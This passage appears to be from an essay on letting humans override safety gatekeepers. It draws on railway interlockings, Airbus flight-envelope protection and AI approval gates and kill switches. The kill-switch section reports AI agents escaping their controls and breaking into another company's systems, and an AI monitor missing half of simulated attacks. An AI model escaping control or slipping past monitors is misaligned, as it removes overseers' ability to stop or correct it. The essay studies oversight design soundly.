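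If each warning is either on or off, the two approaches give the same answers only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single warning is then enough to refuse the action. Zabolotnii tested both on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. With the example weights and threshold, the scoring rule let through 56 of 63 changes that it should have blocked. The stricter rule, which requires every check to pass, still misses faults that no check looks for. It let through 35 of 79 faulty changes for this reason in a second set of cases, which another company's AI model wrote without seeing the design.

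Where a human review is mandatory, it counts as one of the checks. If no qualified reviewer can answer before the deadline, the system waits or stops, and never approves by default. An approval covers only the versions of the request, rules and evidence that the reviewer saw, and the system runs the other checks again before it acts. This prevents a deceived reviewer from releasing an action that fails another check merely by approving it. It also means that a well-informed reviewer can release such an action only under the recorded policy for assuming authority, which the company would need to have written before the emergency.

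Too many requests for approval may also make people careless. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that people who must approve every irreversible action end up rubber-stamping them, and AWS warns of "approval fatigue". Both claims rest on experience rather than measurement. Metere would require approval only for unverified add-on software and let verified add-ons act within their declared limits without asking. The paper's guidelines also rule out any switch that bypasses the gate. The concern about carelessness applies at least as strongly to overrides. If 99 of every 100 blocks are false, someone who overrides every block will be right 99 times but will also release the one action that the gatekeeper needed to stop.

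An approval gate can also fail in a more basic way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a system may record a reviewer's rejection without blocking the action. The reviewer's decision has to control whether the action can run.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known law that gives people a power to override AI. Article 14 requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

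The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so it could well cover the grid controller in the storm. These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. As *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

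The override power in Article 14 applies to the output of the high-risk AI system, which here is the controller's proposal to split the substation. An engineer who overrides that proposal leaves the substation as it is rather than releasing the blocked split. The checker issues the refusal, and it may not count as AI, since the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A Cedar gateway probably falls under that exclusion.

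A company could also sell the controller, checker and backup as a single system. The block and the resulting power cuts would then arguably be outputs that a person must be able to reverse. The provider could answer that releasing an action without a proof is neither appropriate nor proportionate. Article 14 is ambiguous here, but it more likely requires a way to stop the grid controller and lets the provider decide whether anyone can release what the gatekeeper blocks.

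Article 14 comes closer to a quorum in its rule on remote biometric identification, which covers systems that recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This rule, too, adds human checks before an action and does not let two people override a machine's refusal.

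*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes turning duties such as those in Article 14 into checks that run while an agent works. Some checks refer a decision to a person, who must respond within a time limit based on how long the action stays reversible. That is a sensible way to set a deadline, but it would leave the engineer in the storm with very little time, because a blackout isn't reversible. Besanson also cautions that building a system this way does not certify it as legal.

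### Kill switches

Public debate in 2026 was mostly about stopping AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described several measures that companies were building or had proposed. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI adopted the procedure after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI eventually wants to be able to shut down agents in severe cases without waiting for a human decision.

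The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, would build the control into chips, which would run only while they had a valid licence. All these measures stop AI systems or deny them resources, but none lets a person release an action that a safeguard has blocked.

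This emphasis makes sense if the main danger is an AI that has escaped control, and the defences against that danger are still weak. Axios reported that, when 40 simulated attacks were run ten times each, Anthropic's automated monitoring missed half of them every time and caught only eight every time. But a kill switch also raises a smaller version of the override question, because someone has to decide when the system may start again. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to recognise a false alarm before they must pause the agent. An unnecessary pause would waste some working time if the agent writes software, but could cause a blackout if it keeps a power grid in balance.

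### Can people do what the rules ask?

Legal scholars usually respond to a fallible machine by proposing to put a person in charge of it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people behave in that role. The main finding was that people often cannot do what the policies ask. They have trouble judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they both follow bad advice and override good advice.

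Green's second objection was that the policies can do harm. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because a human overseer appears to make it safe, and they shift blame to that overseer when the algorithm fails. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A power company following this advice would have to show in drills that its engineers can tell false blocks from correct ones before it gave them an override.

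Later experiments support part of this criticism. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, that found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert.

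One reply to Green is to design the institution around the overseer more carefully. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, and recommends, among other things, that they decide collectively, serve limited terms and give reasons for their decisions. Such rules would suit a panel reviewing overrides after a storm better than an engineer deciding during one. The experiments have a similar limitation, because their participants judged advice about strangers' jobs, loans and benefits and did not face an emergency.

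## The Bad Aibling train collision: overriding a correct block

Railways have relied on gatekeepers called *interlockings* since the nineteenth century. An interlocking links signals, switches and track sensors so that a signal can turn green only if the route beyond it is safe. On a single-track line, the signal stays red unless the track ahead is empty and no train has permission to come the other way.

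On 9 February 2016, the interlocking at Bad Aibling, a small town in Bavaria, correctly kept a signal red because another train had permission to come the other way. A dispatcher overrode it, and twelve people died in the collision. The interlocking used electrical relays, had been in service since 1977 and rested on approved circuit plans rather than mathematical proofs. Engineers have proved some other railway safety logic mathematically, including for line 14 of the Paris metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. They used the B method, which turns a specification into program code in small steps and requires a proof at each one.

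### How the dispatcher released the train

The fullest account is *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), the final report by BEU, Germany's federal office for railway accident investigation. The dispatcher controlled three stations from one panel. The line is single-track between two of them, Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. An eastbound and a westbound train were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, and the eastbound train was about four minutes late.

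By 06:38 the dispatcher had set a route for the westbound train into Kolbermoor and out again toward Bad Aibling. For a time he believed the trains would pass at Bad Aibling. When he noticed that they were scheduled to pass at Kolbermoor, he moved the eastbound train to a different track at Bad Aibling, but he forgot that the westbound train already had permission to leave Kolbermoor.

He then tried to clear the exit signal at Bad Aibling for the eastbound train, but it stayed red. The block was correct, but he took it for a fault. He pressed an auxiliary key for releasing a stuck track section together with the key for the eastbound signal on the open line, and nothing happened. If he had pressed the auxiliary key with the key for the westbound signal instead, the green signal at Kolbermoor would have gone back to red.

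He then overrode the block. German signals can carry a *substitute signal* called Zs 1, a pattern of white lights used to tell the driver to pass a red or broken signal. The dispatcher lit it first at the station exit and then at the next signal down the line, just after the Kurpark stop.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:38:35 at the latest | The dispatcher has set the westbound train's route out of Kolbermoor |
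| 06:40:47 | The westbound train stops at Kolbermoor, with a green signal ahead of it |
| 06:43:38 | The eastbound train leaves Bad Aibling on the first Zs 1 |
| 06:45:02 | The westbound train leaves Kolbermoor on time |
| 06:45:41 | The eastbound train leaves Kurpark on the second Zs 1 |
| 06:46:20 | The dispatcher starts an emergency call |
| 06:46:56 | The trains collide |

Zs 1 had a few technical conditions, but none of them concerned an oncoming train. At the station exit, the dispatcher first had to lock the switches. At the second signal, the section before it had to be occupied, which it was once the train arrived. Under the rulebook, he was responsible for everything else. He had to confirm that the last train on the line had reached the next station complete, and that no train in the other direction had a claim to the track. He also had to put a reminder and a block on the panel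 against trains from Kolbermoor. Since it was too late to check the last train, he should have ordered the driver to run on sight, which means slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle.

Instead he used a panel function that shows whether a section of track is empty. The rules did not allow this shortcut while the line was locked for another train, and on this line the display was incomplete anyway. Even a perfect display would not have revealed the danger, because when he lit the first Zs 1, both trains were standing in stations and the track between them was empty. The interlocking had blocked the signal because he had authorised a journey that had not yet begun.

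### The warning that reached the wrong people

The dispatcher discovered his mistake while there was still time to stop the trains. His radio could send two kinds of emergency call with similar names. The *Zugfunknotruf* went to train drivers, while the *Notruf-Strecke*, or "line emergency call", went to maintenance staff along the track and to neighbouring dispatchers. He chose the *Notruf-Strecke*, whose name suggests it would reach the trains on the line. When no driver answered he repeated the call, but by then the trains had collided.

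The first call began 36 seconds before the crash. At 100 km/h, a train travels about a kilometre in that time, and a fully loaded train of this type needs 291 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time. The BEU concluded that a call to the drivers could have prevented the collision. The dispatcher had practised calling drivers five months earlier, in a calm training session, and had probably only discussed the other type of emergency call. He had never had to make a real emergency call.

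Eleven people died in the collision, and a badly injured passenger died two months later. Another 26 people survived serious injuries, and 63 had less serious ones. The toll could have been higher, but the schoolchildren who normally took the train had the day off for Shrove Tuesday, according to the trade magazine Railway Gazette.

### The phone and the design of the override

The dispatcher had been playing an online game on his phone, which the rules forbade. In the 31 minutes up to 06:40:47, he played actively for almost 22. He then stopped and did not use the phone while giving the two substitute signals. An expert witness at his criminal trial said an intense game can impair attention for some time afterward. Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, who analysed the human errors for the investigators, thought the game had directly contributed to his confusion about where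 the trains would pass each other.

The distraction helps to explain why he misread the situation, but not why one misreading was enough to send two trains toward each other. The BEU could not determine whether he would still have forgotten the westbound train without the phone. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, argues that the trial focused too narrowly on the game and paid little attention to why every other barrier failed. Jörn Pachl is a railway engineer at the Braunschweig institute that carried out the analysis, so his view is not entirely independent, but the details of the panel support it.

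On the neighbouring stretch of line, the panel showed the whole track in yellow when a train had permission to enter. Between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, the track stayed dark. A small lamp showed that the line was locked, but the lamps for the two directions always lit together, so they did not show which way the train was coming. The clearest evidence was the green signal at Kolbermoor in another part of the panel. It was just below the key the dispatcher had to press to light Zs 1, but he didn't notice it.

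A standard installation had better equipment, which showed an arrow for the permitted direction and required the dispatcher to press two keys to reverse it. In 1984 the West German railway's head office had told its regional offices to add this equipment to lines like Bad Aibling's as funds allowed. It set no deadline, and nobody had done it by the time of the collision 32 years later.

The override was also unusually powerful. From 1943, standard practice in Germany let dispatchers light a substitute signal whatever the state of the interlocking, and in 1948 the railway authorities approved its wider use to keep traffic moving. The BEU found that only Germany and Austria let trains pass a red signal in this way without running on sight or slowing down considerably. *Das Ersatzsignal* (Pachl, 2018) criticises the arrangement because the dispatcher could bypass every technical safety function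 and had to replace them all with personal checks.

BEU's *Annual Report 2016* describes a near miss at Pinneberg, near Hamburg, two weeks after the collision. A regional train received a Zs 1 into a section that another train still occupied, and stopped about 150 metres behind it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such overrides are wrong. But Pinneberg had a different control centre and a different kind of line, which makes it harder to attribute the design's weakness to one dispatcher's phone use.

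Record-keeping did not prevent the error either. A counter registered every use of Zs 1, but not whether the dispatcher had made the checks. Dispatchers also had to log each use with the reason. The log shows twelve uses at Bad Aibling between 12 November 2015 and the collision, including the two for the eastbound train. The investigators found plausible explanations for the other ten, so a supervisor reviewing the log the day before would have had no cause for alarm. The dispatcher wrote the entries for the morning of the collision afterward, from memory, when his supervisor told him to.

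Those ten other uses are also the best argument for having an override. In two of them, a broken-down train was blocking the line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. A railway that never let trains pass a red signal would strand passengers whenever a sensor or relay failed.

### What the investigators recommended

The BEU made six recommendations, all to the companies that run the tracks:

- put the two emergency calls on a single key;
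- set binding rules for adding direction locks to old interlockings;
- write clearer rules for identifying faults and for checking that a single-track line is clear;
- consider reorganising the rulebook around the steps of a task;
- train dispatchers more on simulators, and cover boredom and distraction;
- reconsider the free use of Zs 1 and attach conditions that reduce the risk.

The third addresses the decisive error. The German rulebook explained in detail how to handle each kind of fault, but not how to tell whether there was one. The relevant instructions were also scattered. The rule that a train may not enter a section claimed by an oncoming train appeared only in a definition. Other rules assumed that each station had its own dispatcher, who would telephone the next one before sending a train. At Bad Aibling one man was responsible for both ends of the track, so no colleague could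 object.

In the summer of 2018 DB Netz, which then ran most of Germany's tracks, adopted two rules from Switzerland. Pachl reports that a dispatcher whose signal stays red must now assume that someone has left out a step or that there is an operational reason, and may treat it as a fault only after ruling these out. The second rule is that the first train to pass a signal on a special order, such as a Zs 1, must always run on sight. The railway had parted with the Bad Aibling dispatcher at the end of 2016.

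The first rule would apply easily to an AI gatekeeper. The engineer in the storm would have to look for a valid reason behind the refusal before calling it a false block, and a counterexample from the checker would make that search much quicker. At Bad Aibling the panel didn't show the reason for the block, so the dispatcher had to infer it from lamps, and he got it wrong.

### An override that keeps some of its limits

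The European Train Control System (ETCS), which is gradually replacing national systems, moves much of the protection into the driver's cab. The train receives permission to run up to a set point, the *end of authority*, and an on-board computer brakes the train if it is about to pass that point. If a fault prevents the system from extending the permission, the driver can override the stopping point.

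The procedure is in the European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, part of its handbook for ETCS drivers. The driver first needs a formal instruction from the signaller for that stopping point, then checks the applicable speed limit and selects the override on the screen. The override works only if the train is already at or below a speed set by each country and the computer has valid data about the train.

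The override lasts for only a short time and distance. It ends automatically when the train has passed the old stopping point, when a national time or distance limit runs out, or when the train receives an order to stop or a new permission to proceed. If the train hasn't passed the stopping point by then, the driver has to start the override again. The automatic ending avoids one of the difficulties with suspending a gatekeeper for the length of a storm, because no one has to remember to turn the protection back on.

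After the override, the train usually continues in a mode called *staff responsible*. The driver is in charge, but the computer still enforces a maximum speed and distance. In Germany, according to the track operator DB InfraGO, the maximum speed is 40 km/h and the driver must drive on sight.

ETCS trains also carry a recorder for accident investigators. It stores the driver's actions and each change of mode, along with the time, speed and position, so investigators can see when the driver used the override and how fast the train then went. This is far better evidence than a log written from memory, but it cannot show whether the signaller had a good reason for the instruction.

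The procedure involves both a driver and a dispatcher. The driver can refuse to move without a proper instruction, but cannot know whether a train is coming round the next bend. If the dispatcher at Bad Aibling had given a formal instruction by radio, the driver would probably have obeyed it. Involving two people protects against a driver who overrides the system alone, but much less against a dispatcher who is wrong.

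### Does the override need its own interlock?

Soon after the crash, people in Germany asked whether substitute signals should have their own protection. Railway Gazette warned that this risked a "vicious circle of increasing technical complexity and cost". Every technical system can fail, it pointed out, so every one needs an override. An interlock on the override could fail too, so it would need its own override. However many layers engineers add, either someone can bypass the last one or a fault can strand a train.

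This objection is sound if every new layer can stop the train completely. A train limited to 40 km/h, however, still arrives. If the limit applies when it isn't needed, the passengers are late, but nobody has to override it to get them home. An override can therefore lead to a slower mode that keeps some protection and needs no further override.

A later accident shows both the value of this approach and a gap in the 2018 rule. *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2023), the official investigation of a crash near Dieburg in May 2022, describes how a dispatcher saw a section of track shown as occupied and assumed the sensor was faulty. A freight train was standing there, and its driver repeatedly radioed the correct location. The dispatcher did not believe him and reset the sensor. The next train entered on an ordinary green signal and hit the freight train, killing the driver of the moving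 train.

Because the signal was green, the rule about special orders did not require the second train to run on sight. The investigators recommended extending this requirement to trains that get a green signal only after a dispatcher has intervened in this way. They said the change would not make the error rarer but would considerably reduce the damage. They also wanted tighter technical conditions on the reset.

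Running on sight works well against a standing train, as at Altheim, or a slower one ahead, but less well against an oncoming train. At Bad Aibling the westbound train had a green signal and no reason to slow down, and the trains met on a wooded curve where neither driver could see far. If the eastbound train had been running more slowly, the dispatcher would have had a little more time to raise the alarm, but a serious collision could still have happened.

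The BEU did suggest a small interlock against that danger, which could make Zs 1 impossible while a train has permission to come the other way. A faulty relay might then block Zs 1 when the line is clear, which seems to restart the regress. But the dispatcher would not need another button to get past this second block, because German rules already allow a dispatcher to authorise a train by dictating a written order to the driver. The train could then proceed on sight, and a false block would delay it by some minutes.

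This adds time but does not remove the danger, because a mistaken dispatcher could still dictate that order. At Bad Aibling, a little more time might have been enough. The dispatcher started his emergency call 2 minutes and 42 seconds after the eastbound train left the station. He might not have noticed his mistake until the trains were moving, but a second refusal, of the override, would have strongly suggested that the first was not a fault.

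A power grid is a harder case because splitting a substation is all-or-nothing, whereas a train can pass a red signal slowly. An override would therefore have to protect the grid in some other way. It might allow only the one switching action, leave the automatic cut-outs on every line active, and bar the AI controller from taking further unusual steps until someone confirms that the backup controller can still bring the grid to a safe state.

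## Airbus flight protection: a limit the pilot cannot exceed

At Bad Aibling, one dispatcher could bypass the interlocking by pressing a few keys. Airbus made the opposite choice for the A320, introduced in the late 1980s, and its later airliners. In normal operation, the flight computers will not carry out a command that would stall or overstress the aircraft, and the cockpit has no button to lift that limit.

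These aircraft are *fly-by-wire*, which means computers sit between the pilot and the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The pilot moves a sidestick, and the computers work out how far each surface should move. *Flight envelope protection* is the part of the software that keeps the aircraft within a safe range.

The protection against stalling depends on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses much of its lift and the aircraft stalls. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the protection in its 2010 report on an airliner that landed in the Hudson River. Once the angle passes a threshold, the position of the stick directly sets the angle of attack. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to the threshold, and if the pilot pulls all the way back, the angle rises to a maximum that is still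 short of a stall.

Airbus flight protection differs from the grid gatekeeper in two ways. The flight computers carry out as much of a command as the limit allows instead of rejecting it. They also check a person's commands rather than an AI's, so a pilot who wanted an override would be asking for their own command to be let through.

### Hard and soft limits

Engineers call Airbus's limits "hard" because the pilot cannot exceed them with any amount of force on the stick. Aviation Today (1999) reported that Airbus chose hard limits because they let pilots get the most out of the aircraft more consistently, with less risk of overstressing it. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick fully back at once, without judging how close the wing is to stalling.

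Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, have soft limits. As the aircraft nears the edge of its safe range, the controls resist and visual and audible warnings alert the crew. According to Airways, the pilot can push through the resistance in an emergency and exceed the aircraft's design limits. A pilot might reasonably risk bending the wings to avoid hitting a mountain. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes Boeing's principle that the pilot is "the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane".

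A soft limit is a kind of override that the pilot can use without approval. The extra force required makes the override hard to use by accident, and it ends when the pilot stops pulling. But the override depends entirely on the judgment of a pilot who may be frightened or disoriented.

Accident statistics don't show which design is safer. According to Airbus (2023), loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 percent for the latest generations of airliners, which have envelope protection. Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among these aircraft, so the figure is evidence for protection in general, not for hard limits. Newer airliners also differ from older ones in many other ways, which may explain some of the decline.

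A hard limit can stop pilots from doing something they need to do, as happened during a landing at Bilbao in northern Spain in 2001. An A320 met an unusual combination of gusts while both pilots were moving their sidesticks, and the stall protection stopped the nose from rising for touchdown. *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001* quotes the investigators as calling this combination "not considered in the design". The fault was in the design rather than the sensors, and Airbus had to change the software.

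### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. Three small vanes on the outside of the aircraft measured its angle of attack by turning with the airflow. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, two of the vanes froze in position about eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35°C. Their readings stayed at about 4.5 degrees for the next hour and a half.

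The frozen reading of 4.5 degrees made no difference at first, because it was below the threshold. But the threshold falls as the aircraft gets faster relative to the speed of sound, since a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the threshold fell too. At 08:03:52 the co-pilot, who had noticed something odd on the speed display, switched off the autopilot. By then the threshold was 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading, and the protection took effect and lowered the nose.

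Lowering the nose normally reduces the angle of attack, and the protection stops once the reading falls back to the threshold. The frozen reading could not fall, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot went off, the co-pilot said that the aircraft was barely responding. The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the aircraft levelled out at about 27,000 feet, having lost nearly 4,000 feet.

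Pulling back worked because it stayed within the rules of the protection. Full back-stick asked for the maximum angle, which was 5.8 degrees when the trouble began. That was more than the frozen 4.5, so the computers raised the nose. If stick movement corresponds evenly to the range between threshold and maximum, the pull needed to hold the nose steady at that first moment was

(4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19

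or about a fifth of full travel, ignoring any delay in the aircraft's response. But the dive increased the speed, which lowered both limits, and by the time the aircraft was level the commander had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back just to stay there. At a high enough speed, the maximum itself would have dropped below 4.5 degrees, and no pull would have been enough. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2014), from the European Aviation Safety Agency, warned of exactly this worst case.

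The aircraft had three vanes so that one faulty reading would stand out. Its computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. Two vanes had frozen at nearly the same angle, so the computers rejected the working vane a minute into the emergency. A maintenance display also reported a fault in the third sensor. This was a common-mode failure because the same cold had disabled two of the three sensors.

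The crew found no procedure in their handbook that fitted. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who first suggested switching off the third *air data unit*, the computer that processes the third vane's readings. The crew tried this at 08:36, but nothing changed, so they switched it back on. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that the first two vanes might be frozen, and five minutes later that switching off the second unit might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59. The flight computers had already rejected the third unit, so they had only one source left and switched to a mode called *alternate law*, which on this flight had no stall protection. The pilots no longer had to pull back on the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

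The pilots could not exceed the hard limit, but they could override it by cutting off the data it needed. Nobody had designed this as an emergency control, and the pilots took almost an hour to find it. They had that long only because the commander could still hold the aircraft level.

The crew and technicians also had evidence the protection did not use. The pilots checked their airspeed against the handbook's figures for the nose angle and engine power, and the technicians could examine all three readings over time. An engineer on the power grid would need the same kind of access. If ice had damaged two of three meters on a line, the engineer might spot the problem by seeing all three raw readings, but would learn little from a display that showed only the gatekeeper's refusal.

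The flight computers were working correctly. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), an order from the US Federal Aviation Administration, states that the nose dropped "per design". A mathematical proof that the software always enforces its stall limit would have remained correct throughout the dive. Like any certificate, it would have held only within its world model, which assumes that the vanes turn with the wind. Software with correct logic blocks the wrong actions when its inputs are false.

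### From improvisation to official procedure

Airbus sent instructions to airlines on 8 December 2014, 33 days after the flight. The next day, EASA ordered airlines to add them to the flight manuals, and the FAA did the same a day later. For the A330 and A340, larger models with the same systems, EASA required the change before the next flight. The FAA estimated that the work would take one hour per aircraft.

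The official procedure is much simpler than what the Lufthansa crew had to work out. If the nose keeps dropping and pulling back doesn't stop it, the pilots must immediately switch off two of the three air data units. They don't need to find out which vane has frozen. With any two units off, the flight computers can no longer compare readings, so they switch to alternate law and the stall protection ends. The manual also describes warning signs on the speed display that let pilots act before the nose drops.

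This procedure is a good model for an emergency override because the people who wrote it did the diagnosis beforehand, so the crew only have to recognise a condition and press two switches. But afterward the aircraft flies without stall protection and, according to the manual, part of the speed display may be wrong.

The danger was partly known before 2014. The US Department of Transportation lists an earlier FAA order, from 2012, that gave A320-family crews an emergency procedure for blocked vanes. In that case, all of an aircraft's vanes had jammed during a climb, and the stall protection had activated in the same way. Airlines could drop the procedure once they replaced a plate around the vanes, even though the vanes could still freeze for another reason.

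The 2014 procedure was also temporary. In 2017 the FAA ordered airlines to replace certain vanes on the A320 family. Early in 2020 it ordered the procedure removed from the manuals of A330s and A340s that had received new vanes and software (*Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2020). The FAA explained that a crew might apply the procedure by mistake and end up with more work and less control of the aircraft. Once false blocks had become rare enough, it considered the override the greater danger. Aviation Week (2020) reported a similar order for the A320 family.

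Ending an override when the fault is repaired, rather than on a fixed date, keeps the override available for as long as the fault lasts. But someone has to identify the fault correctly, as the 2012 order showed.

### Qantas flight 72 and the frozen sensors at Perpignan

Unlike the Lufthansa pilots, the crew of Qantas flight 72 had almost no time to respond on 7 October 2008. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, describes how one of the A330's three data units began to produce brief false readings while the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later, false spikes in the angle-of-attack data led the flight computers to push the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the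 ceiling. A second, milder drop followed nearly three minutes later.

Two of the three units were giving correct data, and comparing the units' data was usually enough to protect the aircraft, but the software could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. According to a passage from the investigation quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit would no longer have this effect.

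An override could have helped only after the first drop, because nobody can diagnose a fault and reach for a switch in two seconds. Preventing failures this fast requires better handling of bad data. Formal proof can help, but only if someone chooses the right property to prove. In 2003, an analysis tool called Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight-control software was free of run-time errors such as dividing by zero. That result is valuable, but it doesn't establish that the software correctly handles two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

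False readings can also make a safeguard fail to act. In November 2008, seven people died when an A320 stalled on a test flight near Perpignan, in southern France. The crew were deliberately flying slowly, at a fairly low altitude, to check the aircraft's low-speed behaviour. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. The sensors had frozen at a low angle, so the computers could not detect the approaching stall. Frozen sensors also caused the false block on the Lufthansa flight, but at Perpignan they left a dangerous manoeuvre unblocked, an error that no override can correct. The crew would have needed to know that the protection they were testing was unavailable.

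### Landing on the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, geese wrecked both engines of a US Airways A320 shortly after takeoff from New York. Three and a half minutes later, the captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the plane's stall protection had both helped and hindered him.

In the first seconds, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, long before he would have reached that step on the checklist. According to the NTSB, the aircraft would otherwise have left normal operation and lost protections, including the one against stalling. The stall protection mattered because stress and workload had narrowed the captain's attention, and he was flying more slowly than he realised. In the last 200 feet, the speed was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest that gives a proper margin above a stall.

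Another safeguard made the low speed harder to notice. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but Airbus had programmed it to stay silent while the ground-proximity alarm was sounding, so that pilots would not hear too many alerts at once. The ground alarm sounded repeatedly as the captain deliberately descended into the river, so he heard no warning about his speed.

To land gently, a pilot *flares*, raising the nose at the last moment to slow the descent. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the stall protection inhibited the flare. The NTSB explains that, in this mode, the software can weaken a pilot's nose-up commands even when the aircraft is still below the maximum angle. The aircraft came down steeply, and the impact damaged the fuselage. Airbus had not trained pilots on this effect.

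The captain was low, slow and overloaded. If he had overridden the limit, pulling the stick back a little too far could have stalled the aircraft just above the water. The NTSB had pilots attempt the landing in simulators. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, they came down more steeply than the target of half a degree, at angles between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The real landing was at 3.4 degrees. The simulations did not isolate the effect of the protection, but they suggest that a gentle landing without engines was very difficult in any case. It was probably better to keep the hard limit, use more of the remaining margin and tell pilots about the weakening than to allow an override.

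### When the protection drops out

The protections survive any single failure, according to Airbus, but several failures at once can remove some or all of them. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an aviation safety reference, describes how the computers drop from normal law to alternate law, which keeps only some of the protections, and then to direct law, which has none. Removing the protections is sensible if they would otherwise act on bad data, but pilots may be least prepared to take over just when the protections end.

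On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law, which removed the stall protection. The captain was on a rest break. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

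In normal law, the same pull on the stick would not have stalled the aircraft. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was close to a stall or already in one, and the computers did not restore the protection. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not trained in manual flying at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

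The Lufthansa crew also entered alternate law, but by choice, in level flight and in daylight. The BFU reports that they used the last hour to get used to how the systems now behaved and to prepare the landing. They could manage the same loss of protection because they knew it was coming and had time to adjust.

Handing all control to a surprised person is therefore a poor response to doubtful data. On the power grid, the backup controller could keep disconnecting customers while the engineer worked out which readings to believe. An override that suspended the backup as well would put the engineer in a position more like that of the Air France co-pilots.

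### A safeguard that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force took another approach with its *automatic ground-collision avoidance system*, which it began to install in F-16 fighters in 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because hard turns drain blood from the brain and make them lose consciousness, or because they lose track of which way is up. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and compares this escape path with a digital map of the terrain. If the escape path is about to touch the ground, the computer takes control and flies the aircraft along it.

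Much as in the black-box simplex design, the safeguard acts only when a safe escape is about to disappear. The Air Force and its partners required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that interrupted them needlessly would tempt them to switch it off and lose its protection.

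The pilot can cancel an automatic recovery from the control stick, but the system often matters most when the pilot is unable to do so. In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system levelled the wings and pulled up before the student had fully regained control. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots.

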